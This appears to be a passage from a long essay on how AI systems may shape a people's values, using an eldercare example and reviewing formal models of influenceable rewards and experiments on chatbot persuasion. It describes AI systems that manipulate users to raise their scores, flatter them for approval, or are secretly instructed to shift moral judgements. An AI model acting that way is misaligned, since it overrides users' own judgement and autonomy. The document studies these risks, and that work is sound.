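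Yudkowsky saw that there might be several stable endpoints, each the best by its own standards, and didn't mind as long as life at the endpoint was good. Carlsmith thinks that idealised selves might agree on a good deal. For example, very few would want to fill the universe with helium. So the standard could rule out slavery and the outright abandonment of old people without settling whether a son owes his mother a room.

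Nobody could carry out the procedure on a whole people, except perhaps digital minds, who would then be telling humans what humans really want. Yudkowsky thinks that a person helping a friend should stop extrapolating where the friend would no longer readily agree, because people predict each other badly and like to interfere for each other's good. He also suggests that the wishes of very distant future selves should have more power to stop an action than to order one, though later in the essay he moves this rule out of his initial design. The rule seems sensible for judges, because using an idealised people's predicted regret to block a change is safer than using their predicted approval to impose one.

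### Whether there are moral truths

How a judge should use these tests depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and what could make them true. Suppose first that some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks of them. Growth then means getting closer to those truths, and each test provides evidence about whether that has happened. If idealised peoples reach conflicting moral views, some of them are mistaken. More capable minds may be able to help, as a better mathematician can help with a proof. A people that learned from digital minds that it had been treating its daughters-in-law unjustly would have gained something important, even if it contributed nothing to the discovery.

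Now suppose that values depend on people's attitudes, so that nothing is valuable except in relation to what someone cares about, perhaps after reflection. People can still pick the wrong box, or misunderstand their own motives as Fred does, and digital minds can still help to correct these mistakes. But once the mistakes are corrected, several paths may remain, and no further fact makes one of them right. Carlsmith concludes that a person cannot forever try to approximate her idealised self and at some point has to create herself. If the same is true of a people, then who chooses the path matters much more on this view. Digital minds that quietly steered a people down one of several acceptable paths would have made a decision that belonged to the people.

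The difference is clearest in history (c). If there are moral truths and the duty was a mistake, the silent tutors helped the people, though by luck. If values depend on attitudes, and the earlier people would have kept the duty after reflecting on it, there was no mistake, and the young never received something their people valued.

### Evolution and the authority of inherited values

The origin of human values matters for both views. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine arguments that natural selection shaped our values without tracking moral truth. They adapt an example in which a person believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone had given him a pill to make him believe it. The belief might be true, but he no longer has any reason to hold it. If evolution shaped our values the way the pill shaped his belief,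 they may lose their justification too.

Someone who believes in independent moral truths should find this troubling, because it weakens the earlier people's values as a starting point. It weakens the later people's values and the judge's just as much. Digital minds may have the same problem, because if they learned their values from human writing, they probably learned the distortions too.

Dale and Saad argue that holding that values rest on attitudes may not avoid the argument. The view seems to help because nobody worries about the origins of etiquette, where our attitudes settle what good manners are. But suppose the right values are those that would survive fully informed reflection. A person who believes that wasting food is always wrong might drop the belief on learning how it evolved, in which case it was mistaken by her own standard. The claim that values rest on attitudes is also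 a belief that evolution may have influenced.

Arguments that discredit every value at once are probably the least plausible, but narrower ones could easily come up in a debate like the one in history (a). A digital mind might tell people that they feel bound to their parents only because ancestors who looked after their kin left more descendants. Dale and Saad warn that an AI system that learned to reject favouritism towards one's own species as tribal might also reject well-founded beliefs about the importance of friends and family. The people could answer the digital mind that their sympathy for overworked daughters-in-law has an evolutionary history too. There is reason to be suspicious when a speaker uses such an argument only against the value they want to be rid of.

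Humans also cannot assume that their distrust of digital minds is justified. Dale and Saad consider the possibility that humans are biased against counting the preferences of digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation open to our ancestors. A society that rejected every moral criticism from digital minds because of its source might be relying on this bias.

Dale and Saad think that, for powerful AI systems, changing values too little in response to these arguments is better than changing them too much, because a wrong change could be catastrophic, while people can overcome lesser mistakes later. The same reasoning has some force for a people, which can drop a mistaken duty next year but may find it hard to revive one that nobody remembers. It has less force when the old value is hurting someone. Delay over eldercare would prolong the harm to daughters-in-law, just as delay over abolition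 kept people enslaved.

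## A formal model of influence on changing values

The people before contact and the people thirty years after it would judge those thirty years differently, and an AI system that acts during that time has to follow someone's judgement. Most developers avoid this problem by assuming that what people want stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and work out what a system would do under different rules for choosing between a person's earlier and later values. Their model covers one person and one AI system, so applying it to a whole people takes some extra work.

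### The parts of the model

AI researchers often describe a decision-maker's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state and the decision-maker takes an action. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function scores the step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total score over a set number of steps, called the horizon.

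Carroll and colleagues let the scoring change too. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- $S$, the possible states of the world.
- $\Theta$, the possible value states of the person, each written $\theta$.
- $A$, the actions open to the AI system.
- $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$, a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next value state together.
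- $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, a separate reward function for each $\theta$.

The transition rule covers $\theta$, so the system's actions can change the person as well as the world. Because each $\theta$ has its own reward function, the same event can have different scores under different $\theta$.

Carroll and colleagues call the value state a cognitive state and allow it to include beliefs and moods, because current techniques for learning what people want can't reliably separate these from values. So if the people in the eldercare case merely learned that old people live longer in homes of their own, the model might record this as a change in $\theta$, just as if they had stopped caring about their parents. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) offers some evidence that the difference matters. Its participants' moral preferences shifted over time for different reasons, and some people came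 to take fewer factors into account. They could have become wiser or just bored, and an AI system should presumably respond differently in each case.

### Ambiguity, influence and unambiguous benefit

Write $R_\theta(t)$ for the score that $\theta$ gives to step $t$, and let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total score that policy $\pi$ can expect over $H$ steps if the same value state $\theta$ judges every step:

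$$EU_\theta(\pi)=\text{expected value of }\ R_\theta(0)+R_\theta(1)+\dots+R_\theta(H-1)\ \text{ under }\pi$$

A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the lights of every value state the person might reach:

$$\nexists\,\pi\ \text{ such that }\ \pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}EU_\theta(\pi')\ \text{ for all }\theta\in\Theta$$

In an ambiguous situation, whatever the system does, the person in at least one of these value states would have preferred something else.

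To say that a system influenced someone, we have to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, the policy of always doing nothing. Let $\xi^\theta=(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1})$ be the sequence of a person's value states. The natural reward evolution is $P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$, the probability of each sequence if the system never acts. A policy influences the person if it changes these probabilities. This definition doesn't require intent, so the companions in history (b) influenced their users even though the companies only wanted to keep users engaged. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person.

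Finally, a policy is unambiguously desirable if every value state considers it at least as good as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\ \text{ for all }\theta\in\Theta$$

This generalises a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. In the eldercare case, the people before contact and the people of year thirty would each have a veto.

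### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to his original outlook. By his original values, showing him the theories scores −100 and doing nothing scores 10. By his changed values, showing them scores 100 and doing nothing scores −100. Bob's original values also apply to a future in which he has become a conspiracy theorist, and by those values the system should leave him alone even then.

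Suppose the system shows Bob the theories ten times in a row. If each step is judged by the values Bob has when it begins, the first scores −100, because he still has his original values, and the other nine score 100 each, for a total of 800. All ten steps are bad by his initial values and good by his final ones.

| Who judges | Theories at all ten steps | Nothing at all ten steps |
|---|---:|---:|
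| Bob as he is at each step | 800 | 100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 100 |

A system that maximises either the moment-by-moment total or the total judged by Bob's final values will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, while one that maximises the total judged by his initial values will leave him alone. Most people would probably choose the initial values here.

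But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he wants. His initial values now give 1,000 to ten steps of conspiracy theories, so the same system that left him alone before will keep showing them to him. If he recovered his original outlook for a while, the system would ignore his new objections and convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his values again from time to time might not help, because a locked-in Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories. In history (b), a developer who did not survey people until year thirty would build a system that held them to the outlook the companions had given them.

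### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for what an AI system should aim at. In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is again the score that $\theta$ gives to step $t$. Under each rule, the system maximises the expected value of the formula, except in the last row, which gives a condition to satisfy.

| Objective | Formula | Idea | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | The person living through each moment should judge it | Rewards moving people towards values that are easier to satisfy |
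| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | People judge best in hindsight | Rewards any influence that people approve of afterwards |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | A system that ignores later values has no reason to change them | Can lock values in, or change them as a side effect |
| Natural shifts reward | $\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})R_\theta(t)$ | The values people would have had without the system should judge | Gives up on improving beyond those values, and can still reward bad influence |
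| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, provided $P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)=P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$ | Serve people at each moment without altering how their values develop | Rules out good influence as well as bad, and may leave little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, one step at a time | A system that ignores the future won't try to shape it | Some influence pays off at once, and the system is less capable |
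| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ | One value state, $\theta^*$, is the right judge | Someone has to choose $\theta^*$, and serving it can still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable, and no other such policy is at least as good for every $\theta$ and better for one | Act only where every value state accepts the result | Doing nothing may be the only policy that qualifies |

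Several of these resemble existing practice. Recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time are close to real-time reward, since people click according to what they want at the moment. Chatbots are usually trained on people's comparisons of finished replies, which is close to final reward and may encourage flattery for that reason. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll 2024) describes training a model to win users' thumbs-up, which very rarely led to harmful behaviour aimed at particular users. Coherent extrapolated volition is a privileged reward whose $\theta^*$ nobody can reach.

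Serving people's initial values could change those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his initial self would have wanted it to. Something milder could happen in history (d), where a people wanted their parents to be safe, got machines that kept them safe, and then lost the duty through which they had once expressed this wish.

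Six of the eight objectives can reward unwanted influence. The other two, the constrained objective and ParetoUD, avoid this but are so restrictive that they often rule out acting at all. In the five examples for which the paper gives the best policies, the constrained objective always selects doing nothing, and ParetoUD does so in four, if showing ordinary news counts as doing nothing in the clickbait example.

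ParetoUD does permit action when a person's possible selves agree on enough. Taylor, another invented character, cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both think staying stuck would be worst, so the system may encourage either choice. In the eldercare case, ParetoUD would probably allow a digital mind to treat old people's arthritis. It would forbid the same mind from joining the debate in history (a) if the earlier people scored only the outcome, even though that history is the most plausible example of growth.

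These examples prove that each of the eight objectives can fail, but they do not show whether another objective would do better. Carroll and colleagues suggest only that a straightforward solution may not exist. They also assume that the designer knows every value state and how each leads to the next, which is far more than real designers know. The difficulty therefore does not come from ignorance of what people want.

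### Why patient systems have more reason to influence people

A system maximizing real-time reward would leave Bob alone if it planned only two steps ahead, because converting him would score −100 and then 100, for a total of 0, while doing nothing would score 20. With three steps, converting him scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30. The initial loss stays the same, but the gain from converting him grows with every further step.

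The paper's first theorem generalises this to a simple class of cases. There are two value states, original and changed, and finitely many states of the world. Nothing happens by chance, and a person who has changed can't change back. Suppose the long-run average score available after the change, judged by the changed values, is higher than the best average available without it, judged by the original values. Then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person. The proof works because any loss in score from bringing about the change, however large, becomes negligible when averaged over enough steps. For example, if someone would score every step at 10 without the change and at 11 after it, then even if the change scored −1,000 while it happened, the higher scores afterwards would make up for it in just over a thousand steps.

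Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he can change back, but the reasoning is similar. It also applies to eldercare. Parents who expect little of their children are easier to please, so a system that maximised parents' long-term satisfaction would have an incentive to lower their expectations, even if its designers had no view about what parents should expect.

Greater satisfaction after influence doesn't necessarily mean the system has done people good, and Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which the person's original and changed values both oppose the influence. Under the original values, doing nothing scores 5 and influence scores 0. Under the changed values, they score 25 and 20, so the person prefers doing nothing by the same margin. But influence keeps the person in the changed state, where both options score higher, so ten steps of it total 180, compared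 with 50 for doing nothing. Real-time reward therefore favors influence even though the person always prefers doing nothing. It also requires that a score of 20 from one self means the same as a score of 20 from another, which many philosophers and economists dispute. If the original Bob knew how the totals worked, he could change his −100 to −10,000 to protect himself, and the converted Bob could raise his own score in response.

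Making the system short-sighted does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets clicks within a single step and does its damage later, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon could let a system learn how to make people addicted. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. If engineers repeatedly retrain a recommender to pick whatever predicts the longest viewing session, it can end up behaving as though it had planned the whole session.

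### The same numbers in a better story

Diana is tired, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise, which would energise her, or do nothing, which would leave her tired. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and the trainer doing nothing at 10. When energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and the trainer doing nothing at −100, and she wants it to nudge her in future even when she is tired and would rather it didn't.

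These numbers are the same as Bob's, and so is everything else in the model. Yet many people who would condemn the system that converted Bob would approve of the trainer, or at least hesitate to condemn the trainer. A rule based only on the mathematical structure has to treat the two cases alike, so if influencing Bob is wrong and nudging Diana is right, it gets one of them wrong. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure alone may not identify the right behaviour, even if there is one.

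The best and worst versions of the eldercare case can have the same structure. Suppose the action is "argue in public" in history (a) and "supply companions" in history (b), and the earlier people score both actions at −100 while the later people score both at 100. The model then gives no way to distinguish a people that changed its mind from one that companies wore down. Calling either change growth requires a basis outside the model, such as the conditions on a fair process or the search for a mistake that the earlier people could have recognised.

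A designer could improve these models by recording in $s$ whether people heard reasons and who controlled the channel, and letting the reward functions score those facts. Carroll and colleagues grant that one could call the original description flawed, though they doubt that designers could ever gather everything relevant. But the designer would first have to decide which facts about a process matter. The model would be useful for applying that judgement consistently, but not for making it.

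The model also cannot directly represent what people think about changes in their own values. A reward function scores events in the world, not the change from one $\theta$ to another. In Ammann's example, Daniel wanted such a change when he worked at learning to love jazz. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and think that adding such wishes to the model could help capture legitimacy and autonomy.

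A later proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), treats the whole sequence of a person's preferences as something for designers to regulate. It divides preferences into short-term wants, goals, identity and values, which can change at different speeds and conflict with one another. This division makes the model more realistic, because a companion in history (b) might satisfy a lonely son's wants every evening while slowly altering his idea of what a good son does. Kanwal and Tran ask that a person's values develop coherently, with her reflective endorsement, on the basis of sound information and with limits on manipulation. These requirements are sensible, but they are moral standards that someone adds to the mathematics, and reflective endorsement raises the old question of whether the earlier or the later person must give it.

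### When θ describes a people

Carroll and colleagues remark that $\theta$ could stand for the combined preferences of a society, but they do not develop the idea. What follows extends their model in a way they might not accept.

The simplest version averages people's scores. Suppose that in the eldercare case, believers in the duty score each year of its decline at −100, everyone else scores it at 100, and everyone scores doing nothing at 0. The average is −60 before contact, when 80% believe, and 60 in year thirty, when 20% believe. Thirty years of decline therefore total −1,800 by the initial average and 1,800 by the final one. If each year is instead scored by that year's average and belief falls steadily, the thirty years total about zero, and each later year adds 60. A system that planned for thirty years might have little to gain from encouraging the decline, while one that planned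 for a century would have a strong reason to encourage it.

At both dates, a fifth of the people hold the opposite view, and the average hides them. It also treats one person's 100 as equal to another's, and it would give rival camps of fathers and daughters-in-law a strong reason to exaggerate. Developers already combine people's preferences in a similar way, often without deciding to. Carroll and colleagues mention a finding that, under certain assumptions, the usual training of chatbots amounts to a Borda count, a voting method that awards points to options according to how each voter ranks them. It might be better for $R_\theta$ to represent what a people's own institutions would decide, since people can accept a shared procedure while disagreeing about the duty. But then a system could raise its score by influencing the institutions.

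ParetoUD avoids adding up scores but becomes even stricter, because if every member's values count as a separate $\theta$, people disagree before any change has happened. One stubborn father could then veto any policy that eased his daughter-in-law's work at his expense. A rule that gives everyone a veto favours existing arrangements, including unjust ones. However, this rule would bind only the AI system, so people could still argue with one another and reform the duty themselves. That makes the rule easier to defend for an AI system than for a parliament.

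New generations cause a different problem. In history (c), $\theta$ for the whole people changes greatly even if no adult changes her mind, so checking every adult could reveal no change. A small child has no initial view of the duty for a system to respect, so designers would have to use either her parents' values or the values she would have acquired without the tutor, and these may differ. After a century, a system maximizing initial reward would be obeying people who had all died, while one maximizing final reward would be pleasing people whose upbringing it had helped to direct.

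*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models a whole population directly, giving every person an AI assistant. Each person's values $V$ move towards those of her neighbours and towards $E$, the values that would serve her best under current conditions. They also move towards $M$, her assistant's estimate of what she values, because she relies on the assistant and it acts on that estimate. The estimate in turn follows her values, but with a delay. Leaving out social influence and chance, the two rules are:

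$$V_{t+1}=V_t+w(E_t-V_t)+\alpha(M_t-V_t)$$

$$M_{t+1}=M_t+\lambda(V_t-M_t)$$

Here $w$ is how fast people learn from their circumstances, $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant pulls on them, and $\lambda$ is how fast it updates. If conditions change at a constant speed $v$, these equations imply that people's values eventually trail behind conditions by a fixed distance:

$$E-V=\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

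Suppose each step is a year and $w$ is 0.1. Without an assistant's influence, people's values would be ten years out of date. With $\alpha$ at 0.2 and $\lambda$ at 0.05, they would be fifty years out of date, even though every assistant was trying to be faithful to its user. People might not notice, because in this model they trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both hold values that are far out of date.

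This counts as a failure in the model only because the model assumes a best-fitting set of values, $E$, for each group at each time. Carroll and colleagues make no such assumption. Fitting one's circumstances is also a poor measure of morality, since the most profitable values in a slave economy could easily have been a slaveholder's. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* makes no ethical claim for $E$ and accepts that resisting social pressure can be a moral duty.

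$\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the hardest part to extend. For Bob, doing nothing means not showing him a video. By year thirty, digital minds may be teaching, nursing and advising most of the population, and "nothing" could mean at least three things. If it means that contact never happened, the comparison is with a history nobody can observe. If it means leaving the present systems running, all the influence they already have counts as natural. If it means switching them off, old people in history (d) would go without care because nobody around them remembers how to nurse, and almost any policy would look desirable by comparison. Carroll and colleagues admit that doing nothing is hard to define in practice, and say that designers should be more cautious about influence where it is especially hard to define.

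Even a clear baseline would change over time. South Koreans largely gave up the belief that families bear the main responsibility for ageing parents, with no digital minds involved. By the model's definition, a digital tutor that kept that belief at its old level would have influenced them, while one that let it decline as it did would not have.

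## What experiments and usage data show so far

Researchers can still give a chatbot to some people and not to others, and so observe on a small scale what people value without an AI system. These experiments last only minutes or weeks, and chatbots are a proxy for digital minds, but the results can help answer the underlying question of whether talking to such a system changes a person's values.

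### Conversations with no agenda

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested chatbots that were not meant to change anyone's mind in a preregistered experiment. Two hundred American adults read three real dilemmas, one at a time, and wrote advice for the person in each. Every dilemma set that person's own interests against what they might owe to others. In one, a 23-year-old who does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability has signed a lease two hours away, just as the family's money is running out.

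Participants considered the first dilemma without AI help. For the second, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. Rahman and colleagues had told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" that helps people reason but never recommends anything, and the instructions named no values. The other 50 read a fixed text, compiled from the output of the same three models, that restated the considerations in the dilemma. For the third dilemma, no one had a chatbot or a text.

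After each dilemma, participants answered part of a standard questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, known as the PVQ-RR. It has 57 short portraits of people, and respondents rate how much each one resembles them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Rahman and colleagues divided it into three matched sets of 19, so that nobody saw the same portrait twice. The ratings give scores for four groups of values: openness to change (OC), self-enhancement (SE), which covers achievement and power, conservation (CO), which covers security, tradition and conformity, and self-transcendence (ST), which is concern for other people and the wider world. Openness and self-enhancement make up "personal focus", while conservation and self-transcendence make up "social focus". The main result is the difference between them:

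$$\frac{4\,OC+3\,SE}{7}-\frac{5\,CO+5\,ST}{10}$$

Each score is weighted by the number of portraits it is based on. Someone who rated every portrait one point higher would get the same result, so the formula measures what matters more to a person, regardless of how high her ratings are overall. For example, a person with scores of 4.5 for openness, 3.1 for self-enhancement, 4.0 for conservation and 4.6 for self-transcendence gets −0.4, a little on the social side, which is about where the participants started. If her self-enhancement score rose by one point, she would be just on the personal side. A duty to house one's parents would belong mostly to social focus.

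Compared with people who read the fixed text, those who talked to a chatbot moved towards personal focus by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, a small to medium effect (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). The shift came mostly from higher ratings of self-enhancement, and concern for others hardly fell. By the end of the third dilemma, the difference had almost disappeared.

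Rahman and colleagues conclude that the conversation briefly made some values more prominent without changing anyone's deeper priorities. This is only partly reassuring, because people often consult a chatbot while making a decision. If a son decided during those ten minutes not to take his father in, his father would still need somewhere to live, even if the son's old priorities had returned by the evening.

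People who chatted also spent about four minutes longer on the task than those who read, so the extra time to think may explain part of the shift. The dilemmas belonged to strangers, and nobody talked to a human adviser for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot moves people more than a friend would. It also can't explain why all three chatbots moved people in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues suspect a link with earlier findings that commercial models favour the values of Western, educated and rich populations. That link is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

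### Chatbots that try to persuade

Shifts last longer when a chatbot has instructions to produce them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight scenarios were, on a scale from 1 to 9. In one scenario, a father requires his son to become an airline pilot like him. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four scenarios, the chatbot had secret instructions to lower a rating above 5 or raise one below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

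When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings barely changed after the harmless chats. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the immediate and later ratings were small enough that they could be due to chance.

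The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale or beyond it, and people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody talks to them. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out as the explanation for the change in ratings. But the harmless chats were not about the scenarios, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about a scenario for five minutes. Only 47 participants were left at the follow-up.

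The chatbot argued for leniency to some people and for strictness to others, so the fact that it persuaded someone did not show which view was right. Participants found the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the harmless one. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them. The inference is fairly weak, because people can notice what a speaker wants and still like him.

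*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* reports a similarly lasting effect in two preregistered experiments with 15,985 exchanges in total. One chatbot followed deontological principles, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and another followed utilitarian principles, which hold that the right act is the one with the best overall result. Participants moved towards the principles of the chatbot they talked to, and most of the shift remained two weeks later.

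People may not need to trust a machine to follow its advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that participants considered human advisers more trustworthy, but advice from language models persuaded them just as much in everyday moral dilemmas. The researchers think only people who are convinced by the reasons, rather than simply deferring, are likely to grow morally.

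*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, found that opinions barely shifted when 266 people considered 50 controversial topics, either by reading fixed statements or by talking to a standard or personalised chatbot. The results may differ because people already have firm views on controversial topics, whereas Teng and colleagues chose scenarios that people tend to rate near the middle of the scale. Most people in the eldercare case firmly believed in the duty to house parents, so a single conversation would probably change their views less than the Hong Kong results suggest.

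### How often people hand over their judgement

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't assign people to chatbots, but they can observe how people use them. *Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. A small AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on such a short scale. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, and both models were versions of Claude.

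One of the ratings was for "value judgment distortion potential", which is high when users hand their moral judgements over to the assistant. According to Anthropic's summary, about one conversation in 70 showed mild potential, one in 210 moderate and one in 2,100 severe. In a typical severe case, a user repeatedly asked whether her partner was manipulative or whether she had behaved wrongly, and accepted Claude's verdict each time. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts themselves.

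These are rates of risk. The researchers also looked for actual distortion of value judgements and found none in the 1.5 million conversations, but they could detect it only if a user revealed it in the same conversation, for example by expressing regret. Someone whose values had changed without their noticing would see nothing to regret, so this method could miss them. In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average, while those with signs that it had actually happened received less. Training a chatbot on immediate approval might therefore lead it to encourage people to hand over their judgement, even though some of them would later regret it.

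### Could these ratings settle a disputed case?

The rating rubric defines distortion as movement away from a user's "authentic values". In practice, a rater looks at how often the user asks for moral verdicts, how much is at stake, how confidently the assistant answers, and whether the user pushes back.

Suppose a son in the eldercare case asks a digital adviser whether he is selfish not to take his father in. If he asks eight times in slightly different words and accepts a firm "no" each time, the conversation would probably rate as moderate. If the adviser asks what matters to him and he works out an answer, it would rate as none. Each rating would be the same if the conclusion were that he should take his father in. This is a strength, because raters don't need an opinion on whether he has that duty.

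But suppose the son already finds his father a burden and says so, and the adviser agrees. The rubric would rate this as "none", because the son is expressing his own values and the adviser is only validating them. In history (b), he came to feel this way over years with a companion, which no single conversation would reveal. In history (c), tutors never mentioned the duty, so a young person would have no reason to ask about it. The rubric can therefore identify people who surrender their judgement, but it would miss most of what happened in (b) and (c), the two histories that a judge would worry about most.

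The rubric in *Who's in Charge?* also isn't neutral between cultures, because it treats values as something each person has to discover for herself. In some families, a son who asks his uncle what he owes his father and then does as he is told is behaving as he should. An adviser that tells him only he can decide is favouring the rubric's view over his family's. The experiment by Rahman and colleagues makes this worry more concrete. Their thinking partner offered considerations and left the decision to the user, which is close to the rubric's ideal, and people still moved towards personal focus.

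### Are people becoming more alike?

A people could lose variety even if no individual was badly influenced. The best evidence for this concerns writing. *Technohybridism* (2026) lists experiments in which stories written with AI ideas were individually more creative but more similar to one another. It also lists a 2025 study by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha in which AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Using a range of chatbots may not help much, because research reviewed in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that style converges even when people write with models from different companies. Researchers have also started to look for convergence between languages, for example in news writing (*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, 2026).

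Similarity is harder to measure than it may appear. One common method compares numerical representations of texts, and the title of *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) is a warning about it. If AI makes everyone's essays about equally long, this method could show convergence even when people's ideas are as varied as ever. The subtitle of another 2026 paper, by Burtch, states that AI homogenises syntax but "not (necessarily)" semantics.

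Even a real convergence in writing would not show that values had converged. An Indian student who accepts an American turn of phrase may think as she did before. People can also all move in the same direction without becoming more alike, which is roughly what Rahman and colleagues found. Their participants moved together towards personal focus, but neither their rankings of values nor their advice became detectably more similar. By the third dilemma, though, people who had used a chatbot differed less in how strongly they ranked some values above others. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest convergence in the rankings themselves.

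### How a feedback loop could lock a belief in

AI companies train new models partly on what people write and prefer, and those people have been talking to earlier models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could make a whole population confident of something false. It starts with a mathematical model in which one AI and $N-1$ people try to estimate an unknown quantity $\mu$.

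At each step, every person makes an observation of her own, which equals $\mu$ plus some random error with variance $\sigma^2$. Her private belief is the average of her observations so far. After $t$ steps its precision, a measure of how confident she should be, is

$$p_t=\frac{t}{\sigma^2}$$

She then consults the AI and combines its belief with hers, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. She multiplies the AI's stated confidence by $\lambda_2$, her trust in it. At 1 she trusts it as much as herself, and at 0 she ignores it. The AI learns from everyone's combined beliefs in the same way, with trust $\lambda_1$ in each person. If $q^H$ is a person's total confidence and $q^A$ is the AI's, then

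$$q^H_{t+1}=p_{t+1}+\lambda_2\,q^A_t$$

$$q^A_{t+1}=p_{t+1}+(N-1)\lambda_1\,q^H_t$$

The model gives the AI observations of its own too, which is why $p_{t+1}$ appears in both lines. Putting the second equation into the first shows what happens over two steps:

$$q^H_{t+2}=p_{t+2}+\lambda_2\,p_{t+1}+(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2\,q^H_t$$

The last term is the person's own earlier confidence, returned to her by the AI. She mistakes it for independent evidence and counts it again. If $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is greater than 1, this recycled confidence grows exponentially, while real evidence accumulates only steadily. Chance errors in the first few observations then outweigh everything people learn afterwards. Qiu and colleagues prove that people's beliefs eventually settle on the truth with probability 0 above this threshold and probability 1 at or below it.

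With 100 people and trust of 0.2 in each direction, the product of the three numbers is 4, and the population locks in. If trust is 0.05 instead, the product is 0.25 and people find the truth. It would help if people discounted the part of the AI's confidence that came from them. Within the model, letting them talk to one another just as credulously would not help, because each extra link of trust gives a belief another path back to the person who held it.

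The condition seems very easy to meet when an AI has millions of users, but that depends on how trust changes with the number of users. If the AI gave all its users combined the weight of one person, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people discount the views of large groups. Nobody has measured these trust levels for real chatbots.

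The model also assumes that there is a true answer, so a population could lock in a mistake. If there is no true answer to a question such as what children owe their parents, people can't be wrong about it in this sense, but they could still become far more certain than their own experience warrants and stop considering alternatives.

### Simulated agents and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop with language models. A hundred copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each started with an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising the group's own opinions. After 200 rounds, opinions that had been widely spread were bunched near one extreme on all four questions tested. The simulation illustrates how lock-in could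 occur, but the researchers had told the agents to consult and trust the authority. The agents also had no jobs, parents or other outside influences that might have changed their minds.

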